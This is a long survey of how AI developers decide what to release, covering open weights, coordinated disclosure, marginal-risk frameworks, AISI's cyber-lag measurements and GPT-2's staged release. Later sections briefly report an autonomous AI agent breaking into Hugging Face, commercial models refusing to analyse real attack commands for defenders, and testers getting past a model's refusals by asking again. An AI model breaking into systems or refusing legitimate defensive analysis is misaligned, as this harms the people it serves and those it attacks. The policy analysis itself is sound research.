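# Responsible Disclosure and Structured Openness in AI Research and Release

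## What is released, to whom, and when

Responsible disclosure and structured openness are practices for deciding what to release about an AI system, to whom, when, and on what conditions. Responsible disclosure comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the people who can fix it, then tells the public on an agreed timetable. Structured openness means releasing some parts of a work to some people at set times and on set conditions, rather than all of it or none. Publishing a new model, or a new attack on one, helps people who would check the work, build on it or defend against it, but it also helps people who would misuse it.

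*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charts the main systems for generating text, images and other media from 2018 to 2022. Openness was the norm until 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. After that, developers, especially large companies, increasingly limited or closed access, though language models with fewer than about six billion parameters mostly stayed relatively open. No standards body existed to define responsible release, so developers largely decided for themselves what it meant.

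### The parts of a release

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its task well enough. Developers can also publish or withhold many other components. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components, including a file that records what the release contains and under which licences. Solaiman groups the components into three broader categories: access to the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it. People can do quite different things with each of the main components.

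| Part | What it is | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model on private hardware, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), weaken or remove its safeguards |
| Architecture and inference code | The layout of the network and the program that runs it | Turn a file of weights into a working system and repeat the developer's test results |
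| Training code | The program and settings behind the weights | See how the developer trained the model and, with data and enough computing power, train a similar one |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Look for bias or private information, study how the model learns, retrain it |
| Evaluation code and data | The tests the developer ran | Check the developer's claims |
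| Documentation | Model card, data card, technical report | Judge what the model suits, without being able to rebuild it |
| Findings | A paper on a method, a capability or a flaw | Repeat or extend the work, possibly on other models |

A researcher who has only a model's weights can measure what the model does but has limited means of finding out why. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Researchers put new information into the data and watched the model memorise or forget it, an experiment they could not have run with only the finished weights.

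Developers withhold different parts of an AI system for different reasons. According to Solaiman, intellectual property, consent and privacy are the main concerns for data and other material used in risk analysis, while competition and misuse are greater concerns for code and training details, which other people can repurpose.

### From internal use to full openness

Solaiman arranges the choices along a gradient of six levels. A fully closed system stays inside the developer's organisation, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were fully closed, although their makers had announced them. The second level is gradual or staged release, with time between the steps for research and monitoring. The third is hosted access, which lets people send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and read the outputs, usually through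 a web page or chat program. The fourth is an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send the requests, so outsiders can test the model systematically, build products on it and sometimes fine-tune it. At the fifth level, users can download the weights. The sixth is a fully open system, which also includes all the other parts, as GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI did.

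Staged release describes a timetable, while the other five levels describe amounts of access, and a staged release may pass through several of them. Gating can also apply at more than one level, because a developer can restrict either a hosted service or a download to people it has checked. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because researchers share files within their own circles, where the developer cannot see them do it. Gating still makes access somewhat harder. More open releases make outside audits and community research easier, but they also make misuse harder to control.

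Permission to have a model is also different from the ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, which it divides into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skills) and utility (what the system offers a given user, such as support for their language). Its estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, show how expensive access to a released model can be. At the original precision of two bytes each, the model's 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes of memory, which takes 11 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. The longest permitted input needs another 123 gigabytes and a twelfth processor. At roughly $25,000 each, the 12 processors cost about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. Halving the precision reduces the cost to about $200,000.

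Anyone could download Llama 3.1, but few people could run it at home. GPT-4's weights were closed, but anyone with an account could use it for $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Cost is a weak safeguard because other companies host open-weight models for a fee and developers make small versions of large ones. Solaiman and colleagues cite an eight-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) and runs on a personal computer.

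### Why "open source" fits AI badly

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, requires the code to be in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. For the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that form is the code people wrote, which others can read and use to rebuild the program. A language model has no exact equivalent. Its developers write a training program, but the model's behaviour emerges from training, and according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, even the creators have trouble repeating that process reliably.

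Open-source licences are also a poor fit for AI models. White and colleagues point out that these licences cover a model's architecture, which is code, whereas its weights are data. Most do not address the right to modify and redistribute weights, so a developer might in theory demand royalties after a model had spread widely, though nobody has tested this. Many developers also apply the label "open source" to models whose licences restrict use, which critics call openwashing. Others attach no licence at all. About 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, had none.

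The Model Openness Framework replaces the single label "open" with three classes. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper. Every required component except the datasets needs an open licence. A release with usage restrictions on its weights gets no class, however complete it is.

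The Open Source Initiative kept the single label and in late 2024 published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system". The same conditions apply to anyone who calls weights alone "open source". InfoQ (2024) noted that the definition prescribes no particular legal mechanism for data and parameters because their copyright status is still unsettled.

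The definition falls between Class II and Class I because developers must publish the code that processed the data, but not always the data. They must share what the law lets them share, say where to find public or purchasable material, and describe the rest in detail. The Open Source Initiative defends the exception by pointing to medical AI, where privacy law forbids passing on patient records, and argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) reported that the main complaints included the lack of a requirement for open training data and the fear that applying the term "open source" to AI at all would make it meaningless. Whether a description of the data is enough depends largely on the purpose, since a hospital can adapt a model with a good description, the code and the weights, but an auditor looking for bias in the original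 records needs access to them.

Whether a model counts as open depends on the definition used. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project, as fully open. White and colleagues call it only "source-available", because its licence forbids certain uses. Volunteers who tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition thought BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms were changed. They passed Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. That definition may change, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about its future. "Open weights" is a plainer term, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, whether or not the code and data are public.

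### Why nobody can recall published weights

The largest difference on the gradient is between API access and downloadable weights. Every request to a hosted model goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can require accounts, limit the rate of requests, look for misuse and block a user at any time. This control is the basis of what the field calls structured access. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run them on a machine that never contacts the developer, so the developer can't close an account or inspect logs. Removing the weights from a hosting site can keep them from some malicious users, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, but copies already downloaded still work.

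The same permanence attracts many legitimate users. A local copy stays the same until its owner changes it, and users can also keep private data on their own computers. A hosted model can change without notice, which is inconvenient for a business and a bigger problem for a scientist trying to repeat an experiment.

A developer can start with a hosted service and publish the weights later, but cannot withdraw the weights once they are public. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

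### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Software security has a settled routine for handling information that is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a typical version, for flaws that the company's Claude models find in other people's software. A human researcher first checks that the flaw is real. Anthropic then reports it privately to the vendor or, for open-source software, to the project's maintainers, with a suggested fix where it has one. The recipient acknowledges the report and assesses the flaw. If the recipient doesn't respond, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator. The maintainer writes and distributes a patch, and the flaw receives a number in a public catalogue such as CVE. Full technical details are withheld until users have had time to install the patch, and this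 period of secrecy is called the embargo.

A vendor with no deadline could leave a secret flaw unfixed indefinitely, so the finder sets one. The usual limit has been 90 days from the report, after which the finder publishes whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, has applied that limit strictly. On a page it has since updated, Project Zero (2019) reported extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases and credited the policy with faster fixes, including a 40% quicker response from one vendor. According to the team's figures in Security Magazine, vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported around the start of 2020. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero cuts the limit to seven days. Since July 2025, in a trial announced by Willis (2025), the team has named the vendor, the product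 and the deadline about a week after each report, without describing the flaw.

The pause after a patch has varied more. Project Zero allowed 30 days from 2021, while Anthropic's policy for 2026 allows 45.

Both organisations are now shortening these periods because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it in every ordinary case, with no extra time for installing patches. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic announced its changes three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 otherwise,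 and it will wait 30 days after a patch before giving full details.

Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so further secrecy gives users a false sense of safety, but Anthropic still sees some value in the pause. Silvanovich also rejects basing deadlines on severity, because it affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it.

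People disagree about what to call the practice. "Responsible disclosure" implies that a researcher who publishes early is irresponsible, even if the vendor has ignored the report for months. "Coordinated disclosure" describes the procedure without implying who is at fault. Usage remains mixed. Anthropic uses "coordinated" for the reports it sends, but receives other people's under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduces a "coordinated" policy and, in the same passage, commits the company to reporting flaws "responsibly".

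### Flaws without a patch

Coordinated disclosure can work for some flaws in AI models. If a researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, the developer of a hosted model can try to block it before the researcher publishes. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* cites coordinated disclosure as the precedent for its proposal that model developers tell each other about significant risks and the corresponding mitigations, so that each can test its own models.

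But the timetable depends on a patch being possible. A software bug is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, which the author can rewrite without losing anything the program was meant to do. A dangerous capability may not be a mistake, because the skill that lets a model find security holes for a defender also lets it find them for an attacker. It also isn't contained in lines of code that someone can rewrite. A developer can train the model to refuse, filter its outputs or restrict who uses it, but these measures make the capability harder to reach and may not remove it. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override safeguards, even when the user means no harm and even in closed models whose developers allow fine-tuning. With open weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

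Disclosure can also be slow in computer security. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, became public only after 216 days, and Anthropic will negotiate separate timelines for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards. The extra time is still used to prepare a remedy. But an embargo on disclosing a model's dangerous capability may expire with no remedy expected, and if the weights are already public, the developer can't withdraw access.

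## Weighing whether to release

A developer who can't remove a dangerous capability from a model or recall its weights once published has to judge the consequences before release. That means comparing how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders, and comparing both with what would happen if the developer waited.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote during the debate over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Critics of the delay had argued, using reasoning from computer security, that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy would not protect anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe examined the conditions under which those claims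 hold.

Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also gives little to attackers who can't use it. Some papers contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps expert groups that had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

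The same tests apply to defenders, who gain nothing from a warning about a problem they already know. Their benefit also depends on how many people will start work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Disclosure helps defenders in software because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and installs itself over the internet. It helps less with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Disclosure helps even less in nuclear engineering, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build bunkers that protect people better.

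Shevlane and Dafoe liken much AI misuse to exploiting flaws in locks rather than flaws in software, because it takes advantage of social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to change. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that articles which got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Checking telephone calls for synthetic voices might also require surveillance and would sometimes flag real callers.

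"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than disclosure does in computer security. The paper reasons from examples and does not measure how often each outcome occurs. Its conclusion also covers only security, and research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic value.

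Shevlane and Dafoe set aside one popular argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group can make this argument, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also recommend judging a line of research rather than a single paper. For example, some people dismissed the worries about GPT-2 because its text was too hard to steer for propaganda, but later models that took a headline as input had already begun to remove that weakness.

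### The marginal-risk test

The comparison with what attackers could do anyway is also the basis of a more formal test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed it for models with openly available weights. It measures marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

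1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

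An open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. The assessor can also compare open release with a hosted service, but then has to count the service's actual weaknesses in the fourth step, since people get round the safeguards of closed models too.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had increased the danger to society, though this did not make them wrong. Researchers had also been examining different steps under different assumptions, which helped explain why they disagreed so sharply.

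Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers already had tools for finding vulnerabilities, defenders could run the same models on their own code, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with open models. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. People had long been able to make the sexual images with Photoshop, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no skill. The models ran on a laptop, and people had already used them to harm real victims. Platforms could remove the images and the fine-tuned models, but nobody could withdraw the general-purpose models they were built on.

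Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the test as a complete rule for release. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of openness or the downsides of withholding, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### When small increments add up

Any measure of added risk needs a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two, one limited to the technology of about 2023 and one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the later baseline, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk grows. For example, if each of 20 releases raised the yearly risk of some harm by 5% over the release before, the risk would end up about 2.65 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)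 calls it "a slippery slope" to make each open-weight release depend on a comparison with the last one.

Competition makes the problem worse. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival offers the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards, their own strict safeguards do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI added that it would announce any relaxation of its safeguards and keep them more protective than the rival's.

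Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay the same. For that to happen, malicious users would have to know about the rival's model, switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do. The brief compares the companies with the owners of five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make a worker ill. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

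Including models that competitors have not yet released makes the reasoning circular. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Shevlane and Dafoe's reason for ignoring the next group's paper applies here too.

One way to keep the test but prevent the drift is to add a fixed limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) does this. It comes from the governance organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. Under the framework, developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by fine-tuning, then compare it with existing tools and closed models. A release more capable than the best closed models needs the most testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs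 much less. This comparison alone would permit more dangerous releases every time closed models improved, but the framework also suspends any release that crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological or cyber attack. Developers should also periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

### Whom withholding delays

A single figure for marginal risk can hide large differences between attackers. A state agency may be able to steal a model's weights or use a foreign equivalent, while an amateur has to wait for a free download. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026) models these differences mathematically. It considers a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model and can choose one of four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with minimal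 restrictions.

When a laboratory withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute, but opportunistic attackers mostly depend on easy public access. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and many of them lack the sophisticated adversaries' means of finding a substitute.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes these waits are exponentially distributed, so a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *s* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, their average waits are 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. The baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. Commey also assumes that the two waits are independent, that a substitute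 is either adequate or not, that the laboratory keeps to its announced policy, and that sophisticated adversaries can strip out any safeguards in open weights.

The welfare of society under each policy is

W = ∫ e^(−*rt*) × [*b* − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

where the integral runs from the time of the decision into the indefinite future. Here *b* is the yearly benefit of access, *H*(*t*) is the expected harm at time *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. *I* is a one-time cost for lasting losses, including those that follow from being unable to recall the weights. Harm rises with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and opportunistic misuse adds to it.

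Several results follow. Under controlled access, the discounted time for which adversaries have the capability is

*s* / [*r* × (*s* + *r*)]

and the formula for defenders has *d* in place of *s*. The value rises with the rate, so restriction gives adversaries the advantage exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. With the baseline rates and a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90.

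This doesn't settle whether to release, because release also benefits everyone who has not yet found a substitute. If the model is worth *q* to a group, immediate release adds, on average, *q* × e^(−*st*) to what adversaries have at time *t* and *q* × e^(−*dt*) to what defenders have. After one year at the baseline rates, if *q* is 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers had almost no substitute, so they gain nearly the full amount.

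Different rates can reverse the comparison. If *s* is 0.2 and *d* is 1.5, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Adversaries can also gain more than defenders even when they find substitutes faster, provided the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In a simplified version of the model, the case for broad release improves steadily as *s* rises, and release may become better than control above some rate. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is large enough, control is better at every rate.

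Early access for defenders, the approach of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate *m* and the head start lasts *w* years, the probability of success is

[*m* / (*m* + *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*) × *w*)]

With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (*m* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*s* = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would not raise that above 11.1%.

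Commey then compared all four policies numerically, first with the baseline values and then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The welfare figures have no natural unit, and higher is better.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
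| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best head start at baseline was 1.72 years, but Commey had capped it at two years and advises against reading the figure as a recommendation. The share of input combinations in which a policy was best is also not the probability that it is best. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its overall share rose from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges for the inputs. Commey also assumed that more open policies bring larger general benefits, and varied the size of that advantage but not which policies had it. This assumption partly explains the high share for safeguarded open weights.

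Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. Some evidence suggests that restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands, and its team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens. For now, the decision model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

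### A worked example of delay

A much simpler calculation shows how the value of waiting depends on rivals. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose that a rival will release an equally capable and equally misusable model in *L* months. Until then, each month of waiting avoids *h* units of harm. After that, attackers use the rival's model and waiting avoids nothing more. Each month of waiting also costs *b* units of lost benefit. The net gain from waiting *T* months is

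min(*T*, *L*) × *h* − *T* × *b*

where min(*T*, *L*) is the smaller of the two periods. Let *L* be 5, *h* be 4 and *b* be 1. The table also shows what happens if the lost benefit stops at month 5, because legitimate users can switch to the rival's model too.

| Months waited | Harm avoided | Net gain if the lost benefit continues | Net gain if it stops at month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
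| 5 | 20 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 5 = 15 |

If the monthly loss of benefit continues after the rival arrives, five months is the best wait, and each further month loses one unit. If the loss stops when the rival arrives, waiting ten months is as good as waiting five. Often, part of the loss will continue, because the rival's model may be more expensive or worse at some legitimate tasks. If half the monthly loss continued after month 5, waiting ten months would yield 12.5 units.

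In both versions, waiting is worthwhile only because a month's delay avoids more harm (*h*) than it loses in benefit (*b*). If *b* were larger, the developer should release at once, however far behind the rival was.

The developer does not know *L* in advance. Suppose the rival's arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of five months, and the lost benefit continues. The best fixed wait is then about 6.9 months, with an expected gain of 8.1. A developer who watched for the rival's release and published on the same day would gain 15 on average. That favours tying release to events rather than to a fixed date. Commey similarly recommends reviewing a decision to withhold when new foreign weights appear.

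The example treats the rival's release as fixed, which is the weakness that Shevlane and Dafoe identified. If every developer shortened its wait because it expected the others to publish, *L* would shrink for all of them.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured a lag that bears on *L* for cyber capability. For each open-weight model, it looked for the earlier closed model whose results the open model matched and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

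The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing compiled programs and breaking encryption. The easiest are for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

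The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. The main one requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out. On this test, seven months is about right for GLM-5.2's lag but too short for V4-Pro's.

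AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because they are few and have no active defenders. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly interfered, as V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

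These results weaken the 2024 judgement that open models add little risk in the search for software vulnerabilities. They show that anyone can download a model with capabilities that the best closed models had reached only months before, though not that criminals have succeeded with such models. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had progressed so far that the argument about withholding Anthropic's Mythos no longer mattered. AISI's measurements don't establish this. The open models it tested matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI also warns that the lag between open and closed models does not predict how soon open models will repeat those advances.

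The lag also varies by task. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months. A particular attacker's wait can be shorter or longer than the lag. A state that steals the weights may not wait at all, while a small group may be unable to afford the hardware for a large model even after its release.

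## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that chooses to wait can release its model in stages and use the time to learn about it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of model size, starting with the smallest. A developer can also begin with a private beta for a few chosen users and add more over time. It can launch a hosted model without some features, such as fine-tuning or the ability to operate other software, and add them later. It can also offer a hosted service first and release downloadable weights afterwards.

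*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, explains the advantages of first releasing a model to a few customers while keeping it on the developer's servers. The developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and a flaw missed in testing harms fewer people. Between stages, the developer can look for dangerous capabilities, study how people use the model and give it more safety training.

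Waiting between stages protects people only if some result would stop the next stage. Tse and colleagues, who use red lines to suspend a release, sort models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, and a red one needs a new evaluation before it can go ahead. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the architecture, the model's tools or the form of release. A stage that adds a feature or moves from hosting to downloads therefore needs its own tests. Özcan and colleagues want open-weight developers to have a staged release plan ready as their models grow more capable.

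### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continues any passage of text that a user gives it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and fake accounts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, describes the four stages of the release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same stage |
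|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the updated report |

Four research groups studied the full model before its release. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish that model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It did not say how much of either it would take to change the plan.

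Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's writing. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the articles from the model's output, to imitate a real disinformation operation, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Cornell researchers later asked people to score the credibility of text from three sizes of the model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

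OpenAI considered the last increase small and became more inclined to release the full model. It was judging marginal risk against its own previous release, so small increases could add up unnoticed. The total increase since the May release was 0.84 points, of which the August release had already added 0.65.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the models could produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning.

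Detecting machine-written text was the check with the clearest target. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to middle 90s. The difference matters because people write most text, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and a detector errs equally often on both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, a 95% accurate detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be right. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven would be right.

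OpenAI's November detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company agreed that this was too low for the detector to be used on its own, but published the model anyway, partly to help people build better detectors. Its tests had shown that text from larger models was harder to classify, and that training detectors on such text made them more reliable. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

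The search for misuse turned up some discussion of GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI cautioned that it could not know of every threat. Anyone could run the smaller versions privately, so the company had no logs of what people did with them.

### Two attempts to copy it

While OpenAI waited, other people tried to build the full model themselves. Connor Leahy, a student, trained a model of the same size in about a week on Google's processors and planned to publish it. It was much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, Leahy gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as 43.79 on one standard test and 109.47 on another, compared with 18.67 and 8.63 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, but decided against publishing it because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better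 model. Leahy had also come to believe that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how the pair, who had never worked on language models, adapted Grover's code and built their own training data from web pages linked on Reddit. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied the computing power. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, and the students published its weights. They argued that delaying a model's release works only when the model is hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

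The Brown release did more to weaken the case for waiting than private copies of GPT-2 had. OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but at the time of its August announcement none had published a full-sized version. Some had held back deliberately. Hugging Face and the Grover team followed similar staged policies, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. OpenAI's delay had therefore kept a full-sized model from the public for about six months. Once the Brown weights were available, the remaining three months of delay could hinder only people who didn't know about the copy or couldn't use it.

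The students had not shown that just anyone could build such a model. A spammer without programming skill or donated processors still needed someone else to publish the weights. At least the smallest version has since become much easier to build. Willison (2024) describes how a programmer could train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

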